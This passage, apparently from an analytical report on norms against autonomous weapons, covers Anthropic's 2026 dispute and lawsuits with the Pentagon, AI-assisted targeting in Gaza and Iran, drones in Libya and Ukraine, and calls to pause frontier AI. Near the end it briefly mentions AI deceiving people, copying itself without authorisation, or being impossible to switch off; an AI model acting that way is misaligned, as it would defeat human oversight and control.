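OpenAI and Google kept the Pentagon as a customer despite their employees' protests, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost most of its classified work. Anthropic had been a willing supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and it had earned a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on the two sides' emails and sworn statements.

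Anthropic's rules for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them because it could not read the military's prompts, alter a model or switch it off after delivery. For two years the Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a security problem.

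### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Through the winter Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Judge Lin found that their private negotiations were consistently respectful.

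Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that national security depended on its product.

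Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

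Michael had emailed Amodei that morning to say he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. But Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Michael said the lawsuit would not change the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two of OpenAI's principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Those principles were close to what Anthropic had asked for, but in the excerpt OpenAI published, the limit on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Pentagon policy does not require it for every strike, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would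 have applied whatever the policy was.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". As a competitor, he was hardly neutral. OpenAI could reply that technical safeguards, if they work, may restrain the military more than a clause Anthropic could not enforce. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing the full contract and knowing something about how the Pentagon uses the models.

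### "Not reliable enough"

Anthropic gave a moral reason for refusing mass domestic surveillance and mainly technical reasons for refusing fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that today's frontier systems are "not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards do not exist yet. He also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" for national defence. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

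The Campaign's proposed treaty would ban even a perfectly reliable weapon that targets people, but Anthropic could one day sell the software for such a weapon without contradicting its February 2026 statement.

Other evidence also suggests the refusal was an engineering judgment. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to one of the prohibitions. He cited this as proof that the company wanted a role in military operations. If his account is right, it also means Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions, which people who hold a taboo usually are not. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon by email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations.

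Some of the company's language was moral, though. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and the company said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei had also called for "bright red lines" in a January essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He may have stressed reliability because defence officials were more likely to accept a warning about a faulty product than a moral argument. But Anthropic was not trying to stigmatize the weapons or the people who make them. Amodei never suggested in his statement that building autonomous weapons is shameful, and he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

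Anthropic's refusal on weapons was mostly an engineering judgment by people who took its moral consequences seriously. Most respondents in the Prague drone experiment similarly preferred a human pilot until they read that the machine would make fewer mistakes. A refusal on these grounds lasts only until the technology improves, so Anthropic will have to reconsider it as its models become more capable. The Pentagon can also run its own tests and announce that a model is good enough.

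### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. He added that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits on military use. Voters can hold elected leaders responsible for how the armed forces fight, but they cannot remove a company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon also had its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, and saw no need for another from a contractor.

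Michael's more practical worry was that a commander might find the software unavailable during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports identified the mission as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, still thought the risk was real. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

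The argument about democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not for it to forbid a company that makes tank parts from using Claude for payroll. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition to a new supplier.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also restricts the military less than it may appear to, because no treaty bans fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive allows them. If the United States had joined a treaty like the one the Campaign wants, the phrase would have excluded many of these weapons, and Anthropic would have had much less need for its own prohibition.

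### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement provision that Congress enacted after a 2010 review of supply-chain threats | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
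| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: the label was unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Position in late 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks this label and the ban on doing business with Anthropic | The label stands; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

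In California, Judge Lin had already suspended the government's measures in March. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. It said instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, in violation of the constitutional right to free speech. She thought Michael's friendly email of 4 March was hard to reconcile with his memo from two days earlier, which called the company a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

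The D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other label in April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Under the 2018 law, a supplier is a risk if it might "manipulate" a product so that the product stops working as intended. In September the court's majority held that this does not require a bad motive, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever.

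Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, like "sabotage", which the same law lists. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Henderson and Frazier's reading seems more natural, because someone planning sabotage would not normally disclose it in a contract. But the majority's concern about future versions of Claude applies to any model that its maker keeps retraining, including the models that replaced Claude.

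On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. By early December, neither side had announced a settlement.

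The Pentagon began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. Lin's injunction left it free to choose other suppliers, and even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not oblige it to buy Claude again. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to finish within weeks.

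### What the refusal cost

The original contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the government's measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from military contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The threatened loss was therefore at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about staying. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

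Most of the feared losses do not seem to have happened. eWeek's *Anthropic Sues Trump Administration Over Pentagon 'Supply Chain Risk' Label* reports that Amodei told CBS News the effect would be fairly small. He may have been reassuring customers while his lawyers described the worst case. Microsoft's lawyers decided it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence projects, according to Invezz's *Anthropic to challenge Pentagon supply-chain risk designation in court* (2026). The March injunction then eased fears that Anthropic would become "an industry pariah", a WIRED phrase quoted in Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. Government lawyers later pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. Lin attributed the rise to the injunction, although demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

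The refusal also had some benefits for Anthropic. More American voters sided with the company than with Hegseth, and the government remained interested in its work. In April, Amodei discussed Anthropic's new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency was starting to use it. A company with a less impressive product might not have received the same treatment.

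Anthropic's loss is the clearest example in the Campaign's history of an actor giving up something valuable over autonomous weapons, which is the fourth sign of stigma. But surveillance was also a reason for the company's refusal, and nobody knows whether it would have accepted the same loss over weapons alone. Google left Project Maven in 2018 because its employees found the work shameful, whereas Anthropic's leaders made the decision themselves and explained it mostly by the limits of their product.

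The third sign of a norm is a penalty for violating it, but here the penalty fell mainly on Anthropic, the company that refused. Scientists had boycotted KAIST in 2018 because they thought it was about to build autonomous weapons. In 2026 the American government tried to organise a boycott of Anthropic for not helping with such weapons, and it used the language of shame. Hegseth called the company's conduct "arrogance and betrayal" and promised the troops a "more patriotic" supplier. OpenAI faced a backlash over its own deal but kept its contract.

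Parnell's denial used the norm's language. It may also be an example of the second sign, since he disowned weapons that his department wanted the legal freedom to use, though "human involvement" is a vague phrase. The courts ruled on free speech and procurement, not on the weapons themselves, so fully autonomous weapons will be as legal as before whichever side finally wins.

### Who followed

In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from debating the "catastrophic misuse" of their technology. In April, a month before the D.C. Circuit heard arguments, Anthropic's supporters filed at least fifteen briefs. These supporters included 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, former heads of the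 armed services and technology trade associations. The Clearinghouse lists one brief supporting the government, by Thayer.

This was impressive support for Anthropic's right to refuse, but not necessarily for the refusal itself, since even a contractor willing to build autonomous weapons could agree with the arguments made. The trade associations told Judge Lin that contractors had lost business and feared similar treatment. Seventeen former officials made a related argument in October, warning that the appeals ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

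None of Anthropic's main competitors is known to have turned down a Pentagon contract in solidarity. OpenAI signed on the day of the break, and Google and other companies signed later. Judge Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI and Google had already taken a safer course by agreeing to all lawful uses and adding limits on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon would accept.

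## Autonomous weapons in use and in military procurement

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline expired. American officers picked targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's two prohibitions did not cover this use, because Maven is a decision-support system. It proposes and ranks targets, and a person approves each strike, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks without that approval.

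If armies thought it shameful to let machines choose whom to kill, they would avoid autonomous weapons or hide them. They would also give the person approving a software-generated target time to check it.

### How thin human control became normal

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that engineers and soldiers make norms as well as diplomats. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well inside an organisation. Fundamental norms are argued about in public, but procedural norms grow out of the way engineers and soldiers do their jobs, and outsiders rarely notice them. Once enough armies use a weapon in a certain way, that use can start to look right as well as efficient, and a later treaty has to overcome that practice. They give the example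 of American drone strikes, which 75 percent of American voters approved of in a 2013 poll even though the programme's legality remained in dispute.

Autonomous weapons have been in use longest in air defence. Engineers began automating it in the 1960s because people reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles (Bode 2025, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*). The American Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service in the late 1970s, can track targets and fire by itself. The operator of the French Crotale has a limited time to override the software's choice. At least 89 countries now operate air-defence systems of some kind.

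*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 of these systems and finds that operators have gone from controlling the weapon to supervising it. An operator may have nothing useful to do for a long time and then get a few seconds to judge the output of a machine he does not fully understand. The paper also examines accidents, including the shooting down of airliners over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. People decided to fire in those three cases, which shows that a human decision can be a poor safeguard. Armies changed some procedures afterwards and continued to automate. The paper concludes that armies have tacitly accepted a reduced human role, and that this norm undercuts the one diplomats have been discussing in Geneva.

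Researchers who infer the norm from whatever armies do risk circular reasoning, because no army could then break the norm, and it would be no different from a habit. Officials defending limited human control as proper when challenged would be better evidence. American delegates have done roughly that in the UN talks, where they cite crews shooting down incoming drones as a reason not to set one standard of control for all weapons.

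Military practice can also set limits. In 2021 the ICRC told the CCW that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. It added that its proposed rules were consistent with this practice. The history of air defence could therefore support either a strict or a lax norm, depending on which part people treat as the precedent.

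Loitering munitions weaken several of those limits. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Whoever launches one knows much less than a ship's gun crew about where and when the weapon will strike. Most makers say that a person supervises or approves the attack, but Bode finds that most of these weapons appear to have a latent ability to attack without approval. She warns that armies with this ability may eventually use it.

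### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous case dates from March 2020, when forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints the passage.

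Several news outlets suggested that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* went further and treated the passage as proof that someone had used autonomous weapons. But the panel's word "or" leaves open whether piloted drones or autonomous weapons carried out any particular attack, and the panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously. The battle also involved long-range rockets and howitzers. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought the drone could operate autonomously but said we don't know whether it did. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn read the report as strongly implying the use of machine learning, but noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

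There is fairly good evidence that the weapon could attack by itself, since its maker had advertised the ability, but only weak evidence that it did so in Libya.

The reaction of the drone's maker, STM, is better evidence of stigma than the battle is. Before the UN report, STM had promoted the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and mentioned deep learning. One article about the drone mentioned facial recognition. After the report, STM said that the operator fully performs the drone's missions, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* covered the denial. Arms companies usually welcome reports that their product worked in battle, so this is one of the better examples of the second sign of stigma, denial or concealment. STM may also have worried about export licences or lawsuits, or it may simply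 have been correcting an exaggerated brochure.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose contact with their pilots just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone drops too low for the radio signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and the software locks onto it, so the drone can steer itself over the last stretch without the pilot's signal. There is strong evidence that both armies use such systems. Because a person chooses the particular target, these weapons are closer to guided missiles than to the Harpy.

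A drone is an autonomous weapon if it can search for a target after losing contact with its operator. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had made a small number of strikes without human oversight. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses an onboard computer to search for and select targets. Both sources have an interest in making these claims, since Saker sells drones and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Investigators can identify a drone's computer from its wreckage, but they can't tell whether a person chose its last target. Both armies have probably tried autonomous attacks, but nobody has publicly documented a particular death from one.

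Other Ukrainian developers say they are more cautious. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported their reaction to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike to a person. One developer, Matviyuk, gave a practical reason: automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

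*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* calls fully autonomous weapons largely a conceptual possibility. This is right if the term means weapons completely beyond human control, but not if it includes weapons like the Harpy.

### Gaza and approval in seconds

Israel's war in Gaza is one of the three most reported cases of AI decision support, along with Ukraine and the American Project Maven. The most detailed account of the Gaza case is Yuval Abraham's in *+972 Magazine* (2024), which relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Sources said the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the army knew the program was wrong in about one case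 in ten.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts examine each target independently. Similar accounts from six insiders are fairly good evidence that hasty target approvals happened, but weaker evidence of how common they were. No outsider has been able to check the army's records.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a short review matters. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them mistakes. A reviewer who has an hour for each target might catch eight of the mistakes, so two wrong strikes go ahead. With only 20 seconds for each, a reviewer might catch one, so nine go ahead. An autonomous weapon using the same data would carry out all ten. Both reviews formally count as human approval of every strike, but the results of the hurried one are close to those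 of the autonomous weapon.

People reviewing a computer's suggestions also tend to trust them too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Bode adds that people under pressure prefer acting to waiting. More time helps the reviewer only if he also has other information to check the suggestion against. If he can see only the data the software used, he will probably repeat its mistake however long he looks.

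The distinction still matters for responsibility, because the approving officer can refuse and investigators can question that officer afterwards. But it is a poor measure of how much thought a person gave to a killing. An officer who studies an empty stretch of sea for an hour before releasing an anti-ship weapon into it may have exercised more judgment than one who approves 50 software-generated targets in a morning. A treaty that covers only autonomous weapons would regulate the first officer but not the second. The experts' text once required people to review military targets identified by AI, but American and Russian diplomats had that provision removed in September 2026.

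### Maven in the war on Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a tool for finding objects in drone video, and Google left the project a year later. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a much broader system that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. The system then suggests which unit should strike a target and with which weapon, and an officer can order the attack from the same screen. After the strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

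*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes in the first 38 days. The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds. That rate shows how much reviewing there was to do, but not how long anyone spent on a given target. Many people have assumed from it that nobody could have checked the targets, but many teams work at once, and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war.

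Officials were proud of the speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference two weeks into the war that having everything in one system was "revolutionary". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Neither man seemed embarrassed by the use of AI in targeting, although both described it as help for human decision-makers.

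Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two accounts may describe the same work in different words.

It is also uncertain whether Maven makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which increased. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the increase may have had little to do with the software.

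### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in total. President Trump at first blamed Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and then said he wasn't certain.

By 11 March a preliminary American military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and the intelligence used for the strike was out of date. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was probably on a list analysts had compiled over decades,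 and officers should have checked it again a day or two before the attack. They could have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures, which might have revealed the new walls and the separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison.

Later reports made officials look more to blame for the mistake. In July, CNN's sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings had appeared in the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

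In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed excessive reliance on Maven among the causes of the strike on an Iranian primary school, together with faulty intelligence and old images. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some of the staff running the war had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

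So the earlier and later accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and some of their colleagues then relied on software to catch it. Bloomberg has also reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The error would still have originated with people, because software that draws on an old target list will recommend old targets. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not a witness. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

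Minab is therefore strong evidence that human approval can fail, but it is not evidence about autonomous weapons. It might have happened without any AI. It is unclear whether the speed of the campaign, which Maven made possible, is the reason nobody checked.

The reaction to the strike suggests that military use of AI carries little stigma. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) criticised the United States for failing to take all feasible precautions, an argument that applies whether or not a computer was involved. Lawfare likewise blamed the way the Pentagon selects targets, not its use of AI. The Decoder describes AI as the expected remedy, since better software could have connected the analyst's note to the target list. The Pentagon kept expanding Maven. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a permanent programme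 and ordered every service to adopt it by September 2026. As of 20 September Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, according to 凤凰网, but it did not disavow the software either.

### What armies are buying

The budgets are large, but much of the money listed under "autonomy" buys things that are not autonomous weapons. The table's drone figures come from the American and Ukrainian defence ministries and the supplier, Auterion.

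| Buyer and programme | Size | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| United States, autonomy and autonomous systems, 2026 budget request | $13.4 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and vehicles, and their software; many carry no weapons |
| United States, Drone Dominance, announced in 2025 | About $1 billion for more than 300,000 drones | Cheap attack drones, mostly with a pilot |
| United States, Maven contract | Up to about $1.3 billion | Decision support |
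| Ukraine, planned purchases for 2025 | About 4.5 million drones | Small attack drones, nearly all with a pilot |
| Ukraine, Auterion guidance kits ordered in 2025, paid for by the United States | 33,000 kits for about $50 million | Terminal guidance |

The guidance kits cost about $1,500 each, so price alone would not stop an army from buying many more. This order would equip fewer than 1 percent of the drones that Ukraine planned to buy that year. Ukrainian companies sell similar kits, so the total share of drones with such guidance was higher, but the war still depended overwhelmingly on pilots.

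The Pentagon has also bought less than it intended. In 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years for about $1 billion. By the deadline in August 2025 it had received hundreds. Production problems and unreliable software, not stigma, slowed the programme. The Pentagon responded by reorganising the work, and in 2026 it created its Autonomous Warfare Command.

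Russia, China and Turkey publish no comparable budgets. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia has the V2U. China showed a range of uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at its military parade in September 2025, but a parade can't show whether a person or software selects their targets. Turkey's best-known system is still the Kargu-2.

Weapons makers and defense ministries freely advertise autonomy in flying, navigating and swarming, and some also advertise it in attacks. Israel Aerospace Industries has said that its Harop, a successor to the Harpy, "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets" in what it called autonomous operation. In 2019 the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous, including in lethal strikes. But when asked about killing people, makers and ministries usually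 say that a person decides. Albergotti found no sign that Palantir or the American military wanted to take humans out of the process altogether, though people familiar with Palantir's ambitions said that language models might one day make targeting decisions themselves. Any embarrassment is limited to letting a machine decide to kill a person and hasn't extended to the machines capable of doing so.

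### Restraint or a form of words?

Officials' insistence on a human decision may mean that the norm has force. They could argue that machines will soon choose targets better than people do, but they mostly don't. STM changed its advertising in response to criticism. Ukrainian companies say they keep a person in charge of the last step, even though their country is fighting for survival and jamming gives them a strong reason to automate it.

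The phrase "a human decides" may also change nothing, because almost any army can truthfully say it. It is true of an officer who has 20 seconds to decide, a commander who sends a drone to hunt for targets in a given area, and a programmer who wrote the target list last year.

Some observations would help to tell these readings apart.

| What to look for | If the norm has force | If it is only a phrase | What is known |
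|---|---|---|---|
| A drone loses its link before anyone has approved a target | It gives up the attack | It finds a target itself | Claims about Saker and the V2U point to the second, without proof |
| How often reviewers reject the software's targets | Often enough to catch its known errors | Almost never | No army publishes this; the Gaza accounts suggest rarely |
| Design of new weapons | No mode for attacking without approval | The mode exists and a setting switches it off | Most loitering munitions seem to have it |
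| Software becomes more accurate than people | Armies still require approval | Armies drop the requirement | Not yet tested in public |

The last row matters most because armies currently have good reasons other than shame to keep a person involved. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has probably improved since then, but a commander who saw those figures would have kept human analysts for their accuracy alone, regardless of his views on human dignity.

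Armies also like control for its own sake. Bode and Huelss note that the American military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them, and they quote an analyst who found "a cultural disinclination" to let algorithms decide on attacks. Officers want weapons that act as ordered and do not hit their own side. The Campaign did not create this preference but can make use of it. The preference will weaken if software proves more reliable at following orders than frightened conscripts.

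Restraint for technical reasons, such as Anthropic's refusal, ends when the technology improves. Restraint that comes from stigma should continue even then. An army restrained by stigma would let a target escape if no person could approve the strike in time, even if its software could have hit the target reliably and lawfully. Commanders may already have made such choices in Ukraine, but none is on public record.

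## Efforts to build a norm against frontier AI development

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letters and the pledge against autonomous weapons, has used the same method against frontier AI. Its list of featured letters shows 31,810 signatures for a 2023 letter about frontier AI, about six times as many as for the 2018 weapons pledge. The letter asked less of most signatories than the pledge did, since it mainly called on others to stop.

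Since 2023, AI companies have faced demands to stop development, slow it down and accept regulation, sometimes from the same people. Only a demand to stop treats development itself as unacceptable, as the Campaign treats autonomous weapons.

### Calls to stop

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Other AI development could continue. The early signatories listed by Hendrix (2023) included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder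 Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who also funded and advised the institute.

No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he thought researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. His own company would have had to pause, but his concern about how to use the time is fair.

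The Future of Life Institute's next attempt, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, called for an open-ended prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and Meghan, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement's page gives 71,390 signatures, while another of the institute's pages gives 134,015.

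The statement is an attempt to set superintelligence apart from other AI, as people set nuclear weapons apart from other bombs. It presents AI tools as welcome and superintelligence as forbidden. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had made a similar distinction when he announced the weapons pledge, saying AI could help the world "if we stigmatise and prevent its abuse" (World Economic Forum, *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*, 2018). But the same companies use the same staff and computers to build useful tools and to pursue superintelligence, and nobody can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence rather than another tool.

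### A call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, came from two other organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on specific things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement robustly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

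The organisers give examples of red lines but do not insist on any of them. Governments might forbid AI systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, systems that nobody can switch off if people lose control of them, or weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control". The call also applies this last phrase, which is the Campaign's, to AI in general, warning that such control may become increasingly difficult. This is a case of grafting, though the older norm is not yet established in law.

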